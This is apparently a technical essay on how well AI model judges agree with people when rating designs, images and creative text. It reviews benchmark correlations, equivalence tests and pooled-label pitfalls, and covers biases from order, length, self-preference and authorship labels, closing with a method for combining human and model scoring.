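If the scores follow a normal distribution, the judge and the voters put two generators in the same order about 87% of the time. They prefer the same page 58% of the time when comparing one page from each generator, and half the time when both pages come from the same generator. This judge would therefore rank generators fairly well, but a developer who used it to pick the best of ten drafts from one generator would do no better than picking at random.

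An evaluator can measure both kinds of agreement with the same data. Correlating the generators' averages gives generator-level agreement. The most demanding check of design-level agreement is to subtract each generator's average from its scores, separately for the judge and for people, and correlate what is left. This correlation shows whether the judge's scores distinguish a generator's better pages from its worse ones, and in the example it would be zero.

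### A correlation of 0.94 across generators

In Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (November 2026), scores from a 35-dimension rubric correlate at 0.94 with professional designers' ratings of 16 generators. The 68 designers cast 4,311 blind votes comparing the generators' work on 33 briefs from real client projects, with a human design included for each brief. Gestalt, an unreleased generator, won 90% of its comparisons. The human designs came second with 74%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with 12%.

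The benchmark's home page doesn't identify who or what applies the rubric, so the 0.94 correlation can't yet be cited in support of a model judge. If designers fill in the rubric, the correlation shows only that two forms of human judgement agree. If a model fills it in, the result is much more useful, because the model could then rank a new generator without a vote.

Even if a model does apply the rubric, a correlation of 0.94 across generators is compatible with weak agreement about individual designs. By the calculation above, if a judge and voters shared only a generator effect that made up 32% of the variance, their scores would correlate at 0.94 over 33 briefs but at only 0.32 for single designs. The actual correlation for single designs could be much higher, but we can't tell from the correlation across generators.

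The generators also differ so much in quality that a crude scorer would do well. Eight of the 17 entries have Elo ratings of 1638 or more, and the other nine have ratings of 1434 or less. A scorer that gave the upper group one mark and the lower group a lower mark would correlate at 0.91 with the Elo ratings, but it would be useless to most buyers, who are choosing among the best few generators. The sample is also small. With 17 entries, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.94 runs from about 0.84 to 0.98.

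Contra Labs, which built this benchmark with another company, BenchFlow, has the same kind of commercial interest in it as in the Human Creativity Benchmark. The briefs come from its parent company's marketplace and the voters from its own network of designers. It would also gain if AI developers trusted a rubric that reproduces the designers' votes. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but an outside team should repeat the comparison on designs that weren't used to develop the rubric.

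### Marketing ideas: the contrary case

The 2025 *Creativity Benchmark*, from the company Springboards.ai, found that model judges' rankings of 16 language models correlated only weakly and inconsistently with a ranking based on human choices. The 16 models wrote short texts for 100 brands: insights of under ten words, and campaign ideas and "wild ideas" of under 50. In 11,012 comparisons, 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy chose between two models' responses without a rubric. They could also call the responses too similar or say they weren't sure. Three set-ups of model judges made the same kind of comparison, and each had its own biases. The researchers concluded that automated judges can't replace human evaluation.

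Differences in how widely the generators vary in quality could explain much of the contrast. The best and worst entries on the design benchmark are 810 Elo points apart, while the best and worst marketing models are only about 78 points apart.

Suppose a model judge's biases shift the generators' ratings up or down with a standard deviation of 60 Elo points, unrelated to quality. The designers' ratings have a standard deviation of about 220 points, so the judge's ratings would correlate with them at 220 / √(220² + 60²), or 0.96. A range of 78 points among 16 models suggests a standard deviation of about 20 points, and the same judge's correlation for those models would be only 20 / √(20² + 60²), or 0.32. The same biases could therefore produce both results.

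Noise in the human votes explains less. Each marketing model took part in nearly 1,400 comparisons, so its rating has a standard error of about nine points if the votes are independent. With that much noise, a judge whose scores matched the true ratings exactly would still correlate with the measured ratings at about 0.9.

The human ranking also depended on the voters' country. People in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in Australia and the United Kingdom, where people tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat. A model judge can't match both rankings, so its correlation with human rankings should be compared with the correlation between countries' rankings, which might also be weak.

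The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the effects of these differences separately. One benchmark covers visual work and the other covers text, and designers may agree more about whether a page looks professional than marketers do about whether a nine-word insight is surprising. The marketing judges date from 2025, and the design rubric breaks quality into 35 dimensions, whereas the marketing voters made one overall choice. An evaluator comparing closely matched generators should expect results closer to the marketing benchmark's until a test on those generators shows otherwise.

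### Equal averages, different judgements

A model judge's average scores can match people's even when the two disagree about almost everything else. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) tested a judge on structures designed with topology optimisation, in which software calculates where to put a limited amount of material to make a part as stiff as possible. A designer asked for structures that branched like trees, and a group of AI agents revised the software's settings four times to better match the request. The researchers ran this process ten times for a phone stand and ten times for a beam fixed at one end, producing 50 designs of each.

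Google's Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, scored the designs from 1 to 5, and the agents used its scores to plan their next revision. Four people later rated the same pictures with the same instructions.

| Measure | Phone stands | Beams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score from the judge | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| Average score from people | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| Same score, judge and a person | 32% | 20% |
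| Same score, two people | 40% to 66% | 40% to 46% |
| Kappa, judge and people | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Kappa, two people | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.32 |

The almost identical averages are not evidence of skill, because a judge that gave every design a 3 would also average 3.00. On the beams, the judge matched a person's score less often than expected by chance, which the kappa figure puts at about 25% of the time. It avoided extreme scores, with 89% between 2 and 4, and it often gave a 3 to beams that people had rated 2.

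On phone stands, the judge agreed with the four human raters less than they agreed with one another, which doesn't support Stewart and colleagues' suggestion that it could potentially serve as a fifth rater. The judge's kappa with each person ranged from 0.12 to 0.16, lower than the kappa between any two people. Stewart and colleagues seem to have calculated kappa in a way that treats a one-point difference as complete disagreement, which may be harsh on a five-point scale. But the judge also came within a point of a person's score only 72% of the time, compared with 84% to 96% for pairs of people.

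The results more strongly support using the judge as a rough guide to whether revisions are helping. For phone stands, average scores from both the judge and people rose over the four revisions. For beams, people's scores also rose, but the judge's average fell from 3.3 to 3.1, so the agents received little sign of the improvement people saw.

### An equivalence test for engineering sketches

A formal test of equivalence can have the same weakness. In *AI Judges in Design* (current version August 2026), Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues asked whether a model could replace an expert in rating early engineering sketches. Their main dataset has 934 sketches of milk frothers. Two experts and three trained novices rated each sketch from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality.

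The researchers tested five judges built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Four received nine example designs, described in words, with ratings the two experts had agreed on, and the fifth received no examples. The researchers compared every judge and every novice with each expert on nine tests, which measured agreement on individual sketches, average error, any tendency to rate high or low, agreement on rank order, and overlap between lists of the best sketches.

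Most of the tests used the two experts' agreement with each other as the standard and allowed a margin of 20%. For creativity, the experts' kappa was 0.24, so a judge passed with a kappa of at least 0.8 × 0.24, or about 0.19. If the experts differ by 1.26 points on average, a judge passes with an average error of up to 1.2 × 1.26, or about 1.51.

The equivalence test works differently. An ordinary test looks for a difference between two raters, and failing to find one may only mean that the sample was small. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher names a margin in advance and has to show that the difference is smaller. In practice, this means calculating a 90% interval for the average difference between two raters' scores, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of sketches:

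average difference ± 1.645 × *s*/√*n*

The raters pass if the whole interval lies inside the margin, which Edwards and colleagues set at ±1.0 point.

The test can pass a rater who doesn't agree with the expert about individual sketches. One trained novice's creativity ratings had a kappa of −0.01 with Expert 1's, so they were no use for predicting what the expert thought of any given sketch. The novice's ratings were 0.88 points higher on average. The standard deviation of the differences was about 1.82 across about 875 sketches, so the interval for the average difference runs from 0.78 to 0.98, and the novice passes. Random ratings with a suitable average could also pass.

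The one-point margin is also too wide for this test. Edwards and colleagues chose it because the experts' ratings of the same sketch typically differed by about that much. But the test compares two raters' averages, and the experts' average creativity ratings differed by only 0.20, a fifth of the margin.

The researchers report nine tests because no single test is enough. The table shows how many the o3 judge passed, averaged over three runs, and the range for the three novices.

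| Criterion | o3 judge against Expert 1 | Novices against Expert 1 | o3 judge against Expert 2 | Novices against Expert 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity | 4.0 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 to 5.0 |
| Uniqueness | 7.7 | 5.0 to 9.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Drawing quality | 4.3 | 2.0 to 5.0 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.7 | 1.0 to 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

The o3 judge did better on creativity than most novices, and by one measure better than an expert. In the first run, its creativity ratings differed from Expert 2's by 1.08 points on average, while Expert 1's differed by 1.26. Its kappa with Expert 2 was 0.24, the same as the kappa between the two experts. But the experts hardly agreed about creativity, so a judge could match their level of agreement and still predict either expert's ratings badly.

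The experts agreed most about usefulness, so its pass marks were the highest, and the judges and novices mostly failed. The models did better on creativity partly because the experts agreed less about it, so the number of tests passed doesn't by itself show that models judge creativity well and usefulness badly. If the experts had agreed more about creativity, the pass mark would have been higher, and the judge might have failed there too.

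A smaller dataset of 143 sketches of smartphone holders includes ratings from a third expert, so the model judges can be compared with a human, which isn't possible for the milk frothers. On how well each idea suited 3D printing, the third expert passed all nine tests against both Expert 1 and Expert 2, while the o3 judge averaged 5.0 against Expert 1 and 7.3 against Expert 2. On uniqueness, the third expert averaged 7.7 and 9.0, and the o3 judge 3.3 and 8.3. Other judges came closer to the third expert on uniqueness. The one using GPT-4o with words and images averaged 7.3 against Expert 1, and the one using words alone averaged 8.7 against Expert 2. Because these results came from different judges, someone who has to choose one in advance can't count on getting the best result against each expert.

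The equivalence procedure would be more useful applied to agreement than to averages. Suppose an agency decides to accept a judge if it matches the majority at most five percentage points less often than a held-out person does. On 300 pairs, the person matches the majority 75% of the time and the judge 72%, and exactly one of them matches it on 35% of pairs. The 90% interval for the difference puts the judge between about 9 points worse and 3 points better. Since the interval extends past five points worse, the agency hasn't shown that the judge is good enough. With the same percentages, it would need about 2,400 pairs to do so, far more than support most published claims that a judge is as good as a person.

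### When pooled labels flatter the judge

Researchers who have several people's ratings of an item usually pool them into a single label, such as the median, and score the judge against it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) showed how this can make a judge look better than people on the items that people disagree about most. The study used texts about software, but the problem is statistical and would also arise with designs.

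They re-examined three published tests. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, on how well each explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the ratings spread over two or more points of a five-point scale. GPT-4 appears to do much better than the people on those disputed messages, since its ratings had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, while the people had an alpha of only 0.40 with one another.

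But the median is less noisy than any one person's ratings, and only GPT-4 was compared with it. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the others, people scored 0.57, and the remaining gap of 0.06 between them and GPT-4 was not statistically significant. When both were compared with individual raters, GPT-4 still had a small lead of 0.07.

Choosing items because people disagree about them creates another problem, which holding people out doesn't remove. Suppose two designers vote on 100 pairs of pages, and the evaluator keeps only the 38 on which they disagree. The designers' agreement on those pairs is then 0%. Anyone else, even someone tossing a coin, will agree with the designers half the time on average, and so will seem to understand these pairs better than the designers do.

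He et al. demonstrated this with summaries of computer code, each rated by three people. On summaries where all three gave different content scores, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than that of the held-out people, for both Java and Python. The researchers then put a person in the judge's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. That person led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo, scored in the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30. An apparent lead of this size is therefore not evidence of superhuman judgement.

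Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored lower than the held-out people on every criterion. The gap was not significant for code readability and ranged from slight to large on the other criteria. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, using the prompts that had worked best for the older models. Each agreed more closely with the pooled labels than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. Better prompts might help, but the result is a reason not to assume that a newer model is a better judge.

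With six or more raters, an evaluator can avoid most of the selection problem by using half the panel to identify disputed items and the other half to score the judge. On the disputed commit messages, this reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03.

For those who need one number, the researchers propose a score that gives disputed items less weight. For each item, let *H* be the average distance between two people's ratings, *J* the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and *R* the average distance between a random rating and a person's. The weight *w* is *R* − *H*, or zero if that is negative. The score is:

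Σ *w*(*R* − *J*) / Σ *w*(*R* − *H*)

The score is 0 for a judge that does no better than random ratings and 1 for a judge whose ratings are as close to people's as people's are to one another. Suppose three people rate page B 5, 5 and 4, and each rating from 1 to 5 is equally common across all pages. *H* is then 0.67, *R* is 1.80 and the weight is 1.13. A judge that gives the page a 4 is also 0.67 points away from people's ratings on average, so it would score 1 on this page. A judge that gives it a 3 would score 0.12.

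This weighting makes sense when disagreement is mostly error, but it could mislead an evaluator of designs. If two people give page A a 5 and the third gives it a 1, *H* is 2.67 and *R* is 2.00, so the page has no weight. A judge could be wrong about every design that divides people this way without the judge's score falling. An agency that wants to know whether a bold page will find an audience should list those designs separately and check whether the judge can predict which people will like them. It needs each person's ratings to do this.

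## What model judges systematically get wrong

A model judge can agree with people as often as a typical person does and still rank some generators unfairly. Suppose a person and a model judge each disagree with the majority on 25 of 100 pairs of pages. The person's disagreements have nothing in common, so they barely affect a ranking. But the judge picked the busier page in 20 of its 25, so generators that make busy pages will rank too high. The agreement rate is 75% for both, so it doesn't reveal this bias.

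### Telling a bias from noise

An evaluator can look for a bias by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two pages, and checking whether the verdict changes. Some verdicts will change anyway, because model judges don't always give the same answer twice.

In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) had five model judges rate edited images from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, for the quality of the edit and for keeping the rest of the image intact. They added 13 cues one at a time, such as a watermark or the name of the model that had supposedly made the edit, and reran the judges with no cue as a control. In the control, Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings for following the instruction moved by about 1.75 points on average. With a model's name in the prompt, they moved by 1.78, which was almost all ordinary noise but would have looked like a large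 bias without the control.

It is hard to decide which changes to an image shouldn't affect its ratings. A sticker covering at most 4% of the image changed every judge's ratings more than adjusting brightness or colour did. Huang, Song and Chen count this as a bias because the sticker didn't alter the requested edit. But the judges were also rating whether the rest of the image was intact, and a sticker is a good reason to lower that rating. Huang, Song and Chen make a similar criticism of an earlier study, *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025), which found that visual manipulations raised the scores given by every judge it tested but didn't verify that the manipulations were harmless.

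### Polish, ink and the rating scale

The models that Orwig and Beaty tested in spring 2026 scored AI-generated images too high and hand-drawn sketches too low. People gave 42% of the AI-generated images an average of 2 or less out of 5, while most of the models rarely or never gave a 1, despite instructions to use the entire scale. For the sketches, people's scores averaged 2.95 and the models' averages ranged from 1.79 to 2.19, despite instructions to focus on the originality of the idea and not on artistic quality.

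| Correlation with people's creativity scores | AI images | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Amount of ink alone | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Orwig and Beaty conclude that the models reward polish and penalise simple drawings, but the two sets they compared also had different human raters and prompts. In addition, the human scores for sketches came from a statistical model that adjusts for strict and lenient raters. The researchers then rescaled those scores to run from 1 to 5, so the average partly depends on the rescaling. A better test would have a judge score the same idea twice, once as a rough sketch and once as a finished picture. Without such a test, it's risky to let a model judge compare wireframes with finished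 pages.

"Ink" in the table is the share of pixels that lie on a sharp edge. On sketches, this crude measure predicted people's scores better than five of the six models did, so a model could look fairly good just by rewarding busy drawings. To check for this, Orwig and Beaty adjusted each model's correlation for ink. If *M* is the model, *P* is people and *I* is ink, the adjusted correlation is:

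(*r*_MP − *r*_MI × *r*_PI) / √[(1 − *r*_MI²)(1 − *r*_PI²)]

After the adjustment for ink, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.68 to 0.56, so it clearly responds to more than ink. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.29 to 0.17, which leaves very little. The adjustment made almost no difference on the AI images.

Working backwards through the formula gives a correlation with ink of about 0.47 for Gemini's ratings and about 0.26 for GPT-5.4 Mini's, compared with 0.64 for people's scores. Pooling scores from many raters raises the human figure by removing noise that would weaken the correlation. Even so, these results don't show that models reward ink more than people do. Both may be right to reward it, since developing an idea takes some lines. But if rewarding ink is a bias, models and people share it, and it makes the models' agreement with people look better than it should.

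Model judges can also be lenient when they assess interfaces. In *The Single-File Test* (2026), a Gemini judge scored generated web pages higher than the only human evaluator did, especially on whether they worked, though that evaluator may have been strict. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 assessed written advice on improving interfaces and approved 43% of the advice that people had rejected.

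### Faults in structure

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) tested whether a model judge that agrees with people overall also detects the same faults. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images overall and on looks, artifacts, anatomy, style, whether the requested objects were present and how those objects were arranged. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.46, close to the 0.50 of PickScore, a small model trained on human preferences. Having only one human rater per pair probably lowered both correlations.

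People's overall ratings were strongly related to every quality except whether the requested objects were present. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings followed that quality closely, and it was also the one on which GPT-4o agreed with people most. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate qualities were barely related to one another. This could mean that it distinguished the qualities better than people, who tend to let their rating of one quality influence their rating of another, or just that its ratings were noisy.

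One test of anatomical judgment used figures rendered from a 3D model of the human body, so the correct answers were known. Half the figures had normal joint positions and half had joints bent in impossible ways. Asked whether each figure was anatomically correct, a human evaluator was right 78.2% of the time. Five general models scored between 47.7% and 52.0%, no better than guessing, and a model trained for the task reached only 57.6%. The models tended to reject energetic but possible poses, such as a person kicking a football.

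Parthasarathy and colleagues then asked the models to give the joint angles before their verdict. The angles were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%, so the models could roughly measure a pose but couldn't tell whether a body could hold it. The researchers suggest that the cause is training, because image-reading models learn largely by matching pictures to captions, which mention a footballer but rarely say whether the footballer's knee bends the right way. The angle experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

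Those models date from 2024, and the rendered figures differ from most generated pictures. Tests of later models suggest that the weakness remained at the end of 2025. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) used medical images of unusual anatomy and found that models answered "five" for 74% of hands with more than five fingers. Mentioning rare variants in the prompt helped only modestly. Rejecting a real kick and overlooking a sixth finger are opposite mistakes, but both could come from relying on what bodies usually look like.

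*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) defines a related failure, prototypicality bias, in which a judge scores a typical-looking image that violates the prompt above a correct but less typical one. A judge with this bias would be especially bad at scoring creativity, because it would penalize originality.

When Deng and colleagues damaged the layout or typography of web pages, the model judges' scores usually stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that judges failed to recognise when two pages did the same job in different ways, even if only the wording of a title differed. Judges that read the code often wrongly concluded that a feature worked, while agents that clicked through the page missed working features.

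A fair test for structural faults needs unusual designs that are correct as well as designs with planted faults. On the pottery studio's page A, the headline that overlaps the pot is a fault, but the dates running along the pot's curve are deliberate. A judge that flags both is only detecting that the page is unusual. The evaluator should count false alarms as well as faults found, because otherwise a judge that flags everything unusual will score well.

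### Context that people use

People also judge creativity by things outside the design, such as who is selling it and whether it is in fashion. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found in people's judgements. Several of the models were small versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the models rated 17 standards as important, including every standard about novelty but only one of the five about social, market or reputational context. The count for individual models ranged from 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 20 for GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast.

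A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match how it scores real ideas, so Lyu and colleagues also ran an experiment with written descriptions of 15 Kickstarter products. Some descriptions had an extra sentence about context, such as the product's brand. That sentence raised creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average among 1,195 people, but by 0.01 points among the models. People's ratings rose most with sentences about fashionability (0.33 points) and brand (0.29).

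The models may not be the ones making a mistake here, because a famous brand doesn't make a product more inventive. A judge that ignores reputation may be better than a person at assessing whether the pottery studio's page is original, but it misses something that affects how prospective students will react.

In another of the three studies, people and models scored 1,103 short written ideas. The two models with the broadest standards agreed most with people (correlations of 0.52 and 0.49), and the two with the narrowest agreed least (0.41 each). The study included only six models, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

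All of this work used text. An evaluator could run the same experiment on designs by adding one true sentence about the client to the brief and comparing how much people's scores and the judge's scores change. The choice of people also matters. In *Jury Duty* (2026), two cultural groups agreed about what generated images showed, but their evaluations of the images correlated at −0.12, so no judge could match both groups.

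### The order of the candidates

A judge comparing two designs may favour one because of its place in the prompt. Evaluators can detect this by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on text in *LLMAdBench*. Eight leading models compared versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The most consistent judge gave incompatible verdicts on 24% of pairs, and the average was 31%. These figures include changes between a winner and a tie, and any changes that would have occurred if the same prompt had simply been repeated. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) required four judges to pick a winner every time, and they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs.

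The effect of order can be larger with images. When Huang, Song and Chen swapped the order of two edits of the same picture, Qwen3.5 Plus changed 60.9% of its verdicts, compared with 10.5% when they repeated the question unchanged. About half of its verdicts therefore depended on the order. Accepting a winner only if both orders agree, the usual precaution, would leave at most 39% of pairs, probably the easier ones. Li and colleagues told their model judges to ignore the position of the web pages they compared, but only swapping the pages can show whether that instruction worked.

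The order in which a judge sees two designs matters most when its preference between them is weak. Suppose it prefers page A to page B with strength *q*, and being first adds *b*. Page A's advantage is *q* + *b* when it comes first and *q* − *b* when it comes second, so swapping the order changes the winner only if *b* is larger in magnitude than *q*. Randomising the order averages out this bias over hundreds of pairs, but *b* can still decide a single close comparison, such as the choice between the two best drafts.

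Model judges become less reliable when they see many designs at once. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B eight images in one message and asked for the best. Shuffling the images changed the winner in 62.5% of groups. They also started with three images and added a fourth that lost to both of the leading ones in direct comparisons. Adding it shouldn't affect which of those two is better, but across five open models, the winner in 34% to 46% of sets depended on which of fifty worse images they added. When the fifty were near-identical copies of one worse image, the winner varied in 9% to 18% of sets.

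Trying fifty images amounts to searching for one that changes the winner. In ordinary use, adding a single worse image changed the winner about as often as adding a plain grey square did. People also change their minds when someone adds an inferior option. The problem almost disappeared when Chang and colleagues showed the judge only two images at a time, in both orders, and combined the answers.

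### Longer and more elaborate work

A judge's preference for long answers is hard to measure, because longer answers may be better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore takes how often a judge chooses the longer text and subtracts how often people do. On most criteria and in most languages, the majority of its twelve judges favoured the longer text more than people did.

Model judges can also favor length less than people do. In *DSArena*, which compares data-analysis reports, people chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, while three model judges did so 57.6% of the time on average. But the judges had a stronger preference than people for analyses that took more steps with software tools and produced more files. Whether judges favor quantity more than people do therefore depends on what is being counted.

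When Ghiasvand and colleagues set a word limit for photography critiques, every judge's preference for the models' critiques fell, by between 6 and 19 percentage points. Length bias doesn't explain the whole drop, because shorter critiques usually contain less advice.

None of these studies tested whether judges favour busier pages or posters. An evaluator who already has human votes can find out with little extra work by marking which page in each pair has more on it. If people chose the busier page in 52% of pairs and the judge chose it in 64%, the judge favoured busy pages 12 percentage points more often than people did. The same comparison works for any feature software can measure, such as page length or number of pictures.

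### A judge's own work

Many evaluators worry that a judge will favour designs by its own model or by others from the same company. But a judge that often picks its own model's designs may be right, so the comparison needs a baseline. *PRIMEAPE* measures how much more a judge favours a related generator than people do, then subtracts the same measure for six unrelated judges. Most of the results were positive, which indicates some favouritism. If all the judges compare the same pairs, however, the human votes cancel out in the subtraction, so the method can detect a preference peculiar to one judge but would miss any that all the judges share.

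*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether model judges favour their own text. In one study it cites, 20 judges compared texts of equal quality, and eight favoured their own writing while nine marked it down. Another study found that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. This would often favour a judge's own writing, even if the judge didn't recognise it.

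There is less evidence on whether models favour their own images and pages. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to favour their own image captions, and sometimes those of related models, but captions are text. In *The Single-File Test*, Gemini preferred Gemini's web pages overall in 11 experiments, and the human evaluator agreed every time. With only 17 experiments to compare, the study could have missed a moderate bias.

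*MDMR-Bench* (2026) scored image generators with Gemini 3 Pro, then again with GPT-5.4. The same three generators ranked highest both times, one made by OpenAI and two by Google. That suggests the judges' company ties had little influence on the ranking. But both judges used checklists that Gemini had written, so GPT-5.4 wasn't a fully independent judge.

The risk that a model will favor its own work may be greater for web pages than for pictures, because the same language model can write a page's code and then judge it. GPT-6 Astra placed first in *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0*, where it was also the only judge. It may well deserve first place, but checking would require rescoring the designs with other companies' models and comparing all the results with people's votes.

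### Human and AI labels

People tend to mark creative work down when they believe AI made it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in many styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version of each passage better matched the intended style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

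| Labels | People choosing the AI version | Models choosing the AI version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of the labels, which is 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for models. The human label named Queneau, so some of the effect on people may be respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the models' test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the effect was about as large. They suggest that models absorbed the prejudice from human writing and the human preferences used in training. That could explain why models have the prejudice, but not why it is so much stronger in them than in people.

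There seems to be no equivalent experiment with images or web pages. Since people's bias extends to pictures, a cautious evaluator should assume that model judges may be biased too, and remove any sign of who made a design. If the judge receives a page's code, this includes comments or tags that name the generator.

Models react strongly to authorship, which is odd given Lyu and colleagues' finding that they hardly react to a brand. They also react to other evaluators' supposed opinions. When Huang, Song and Chen falsely told five models judging edited images that most evaluators liked an edit, all five rated that edit higher. When the false majority favoured the edit that people had actually rejected, every model agreed less with people. Showing a model the votes so far would therefore bias its judgment.

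### Why adding judges helps less than expected

Averaging scores across a panel of judges can cancel biases that point in different directions. Suppose a panel has three models, each from a different company, and each gives its own company's designs 6 extra points. Each company's designs gain 2 points on average, so the three stay level, but a fourth company with no model on the panel falls 2 points behind. Koyama and colleagues found that combining several models reduced favouritism in practice.

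Averaging the scores of several judges can't remove a bias they all share. Orwig and Beaty's six models, for example, all scored AI images higher on average than people did. In *LLMAdBench*, all eight models preferred advertisements at the end of an answer, with a single exception in one of the two conditions. People preferred that position only when the advertisement was labeled "sponsored". A majority vote of the eight models predicted people's choices less accurately than one small model that Ai and colleagues trained on human votes.

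Judges also make many of the same mistakes on individual items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. Under the same correction used for human votes that share a brief, the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. People share errors too, but less. The same calculation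 gave the equivalent of 5.8 independent judges for people on the first set, and between 4.0 and 4.8 on the other two.

Other panels have done slightly better. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and using different model families or prompts did not remove their shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product descriptions with a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. The panel outperformed each of its members and was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another company's model helps more than adding another prompt.

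All of these figures come from tests on text. The closest test on designs is Rusia and colleagues' study of which interface designs look alike. A panel of six model judges matched people's answers in 86.8% of cases, and the best single judge matched them in 88.5%. With fewer than 80 cases each, this difference is too small to matter, so the panel showed no clear gain over the best judge. However, the researchers could identify that judge only because they had human answers.

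Agreement between two unrelated judges is also ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 agreed on 85.8% of the pairs of photography critiques that Ghiasvand and colleagues gave them. Both may have picked the more useful critiques, or they may share a preference that photographers don't have.

An evaluator can measure the judges' shared errors on about 100 pairs that people have already voted on. The evaluator records whether each judge disagreed with the human majority on each pair, then correlates those records between judges. If the average correlation for three judges is 0.39, as in Kohli's test, they provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent judges. Three votes for the pottery studio's page B would then be stronger evidence than one vote, but weaker than two independent votes.

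## Using people and model judges together

Suppose an agency has four generators answer 500 briefs each. People can't look carefully at all 2,000 designs, and a model judge may favour some generators for the wrong reasons. The agency can still let the judge do most of the scoring, provided that people score enough of the same designs to measure its mistakes.

### Who does what

Software first rejects designs that don't load or that have measurable faults, such as text too small to read. The model judge then answers specific yes-or-no questions about the rest, for example whether any text overlaps a picture. People vote on the designs that pass, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

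The model judge shouldn't reject any design for its looks or its idea at this stage. Some model judges score typical designs above unusual ones, so a cut-off on an overall score could remove the pages that people would find most original.

Before any screening, the agency also draws a random sample of, say, 200 of the 2,000 designs and sends it to both the judge and people, who aren't told which designs the judge rejected. If the judge rejects 400 of the 2,000, about 40 of those will be in the sample. If people find eight of the 40 acceptable, the judge is wrong about roughly a fifth of its rejections, or 80 designs, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 35%. People's ratings of the sampled designs that passed show how many faults the judge missed. That number may be large, since the judges that Deng and colleagues tested usually gave damaged pages the same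 score as clean ones.

### Correcting the judge's average

The 200 shared designs can also correct the judge's average score. Suppose the judge gives all 2,000 designs an average of 3.60 out of 5. On the shared designs, it averages 3.56 and people average 2.96, so it scores 0.60 too high. Subtracting this difference from 3.60 gives a corrected average of 3.00.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the corrected figure is right on average whatever the sample sizes, although an estimate from any one small sample can still be far off. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to scores that combine many smaller judgements, which could help when raters check single rubric items instead of whole designs.

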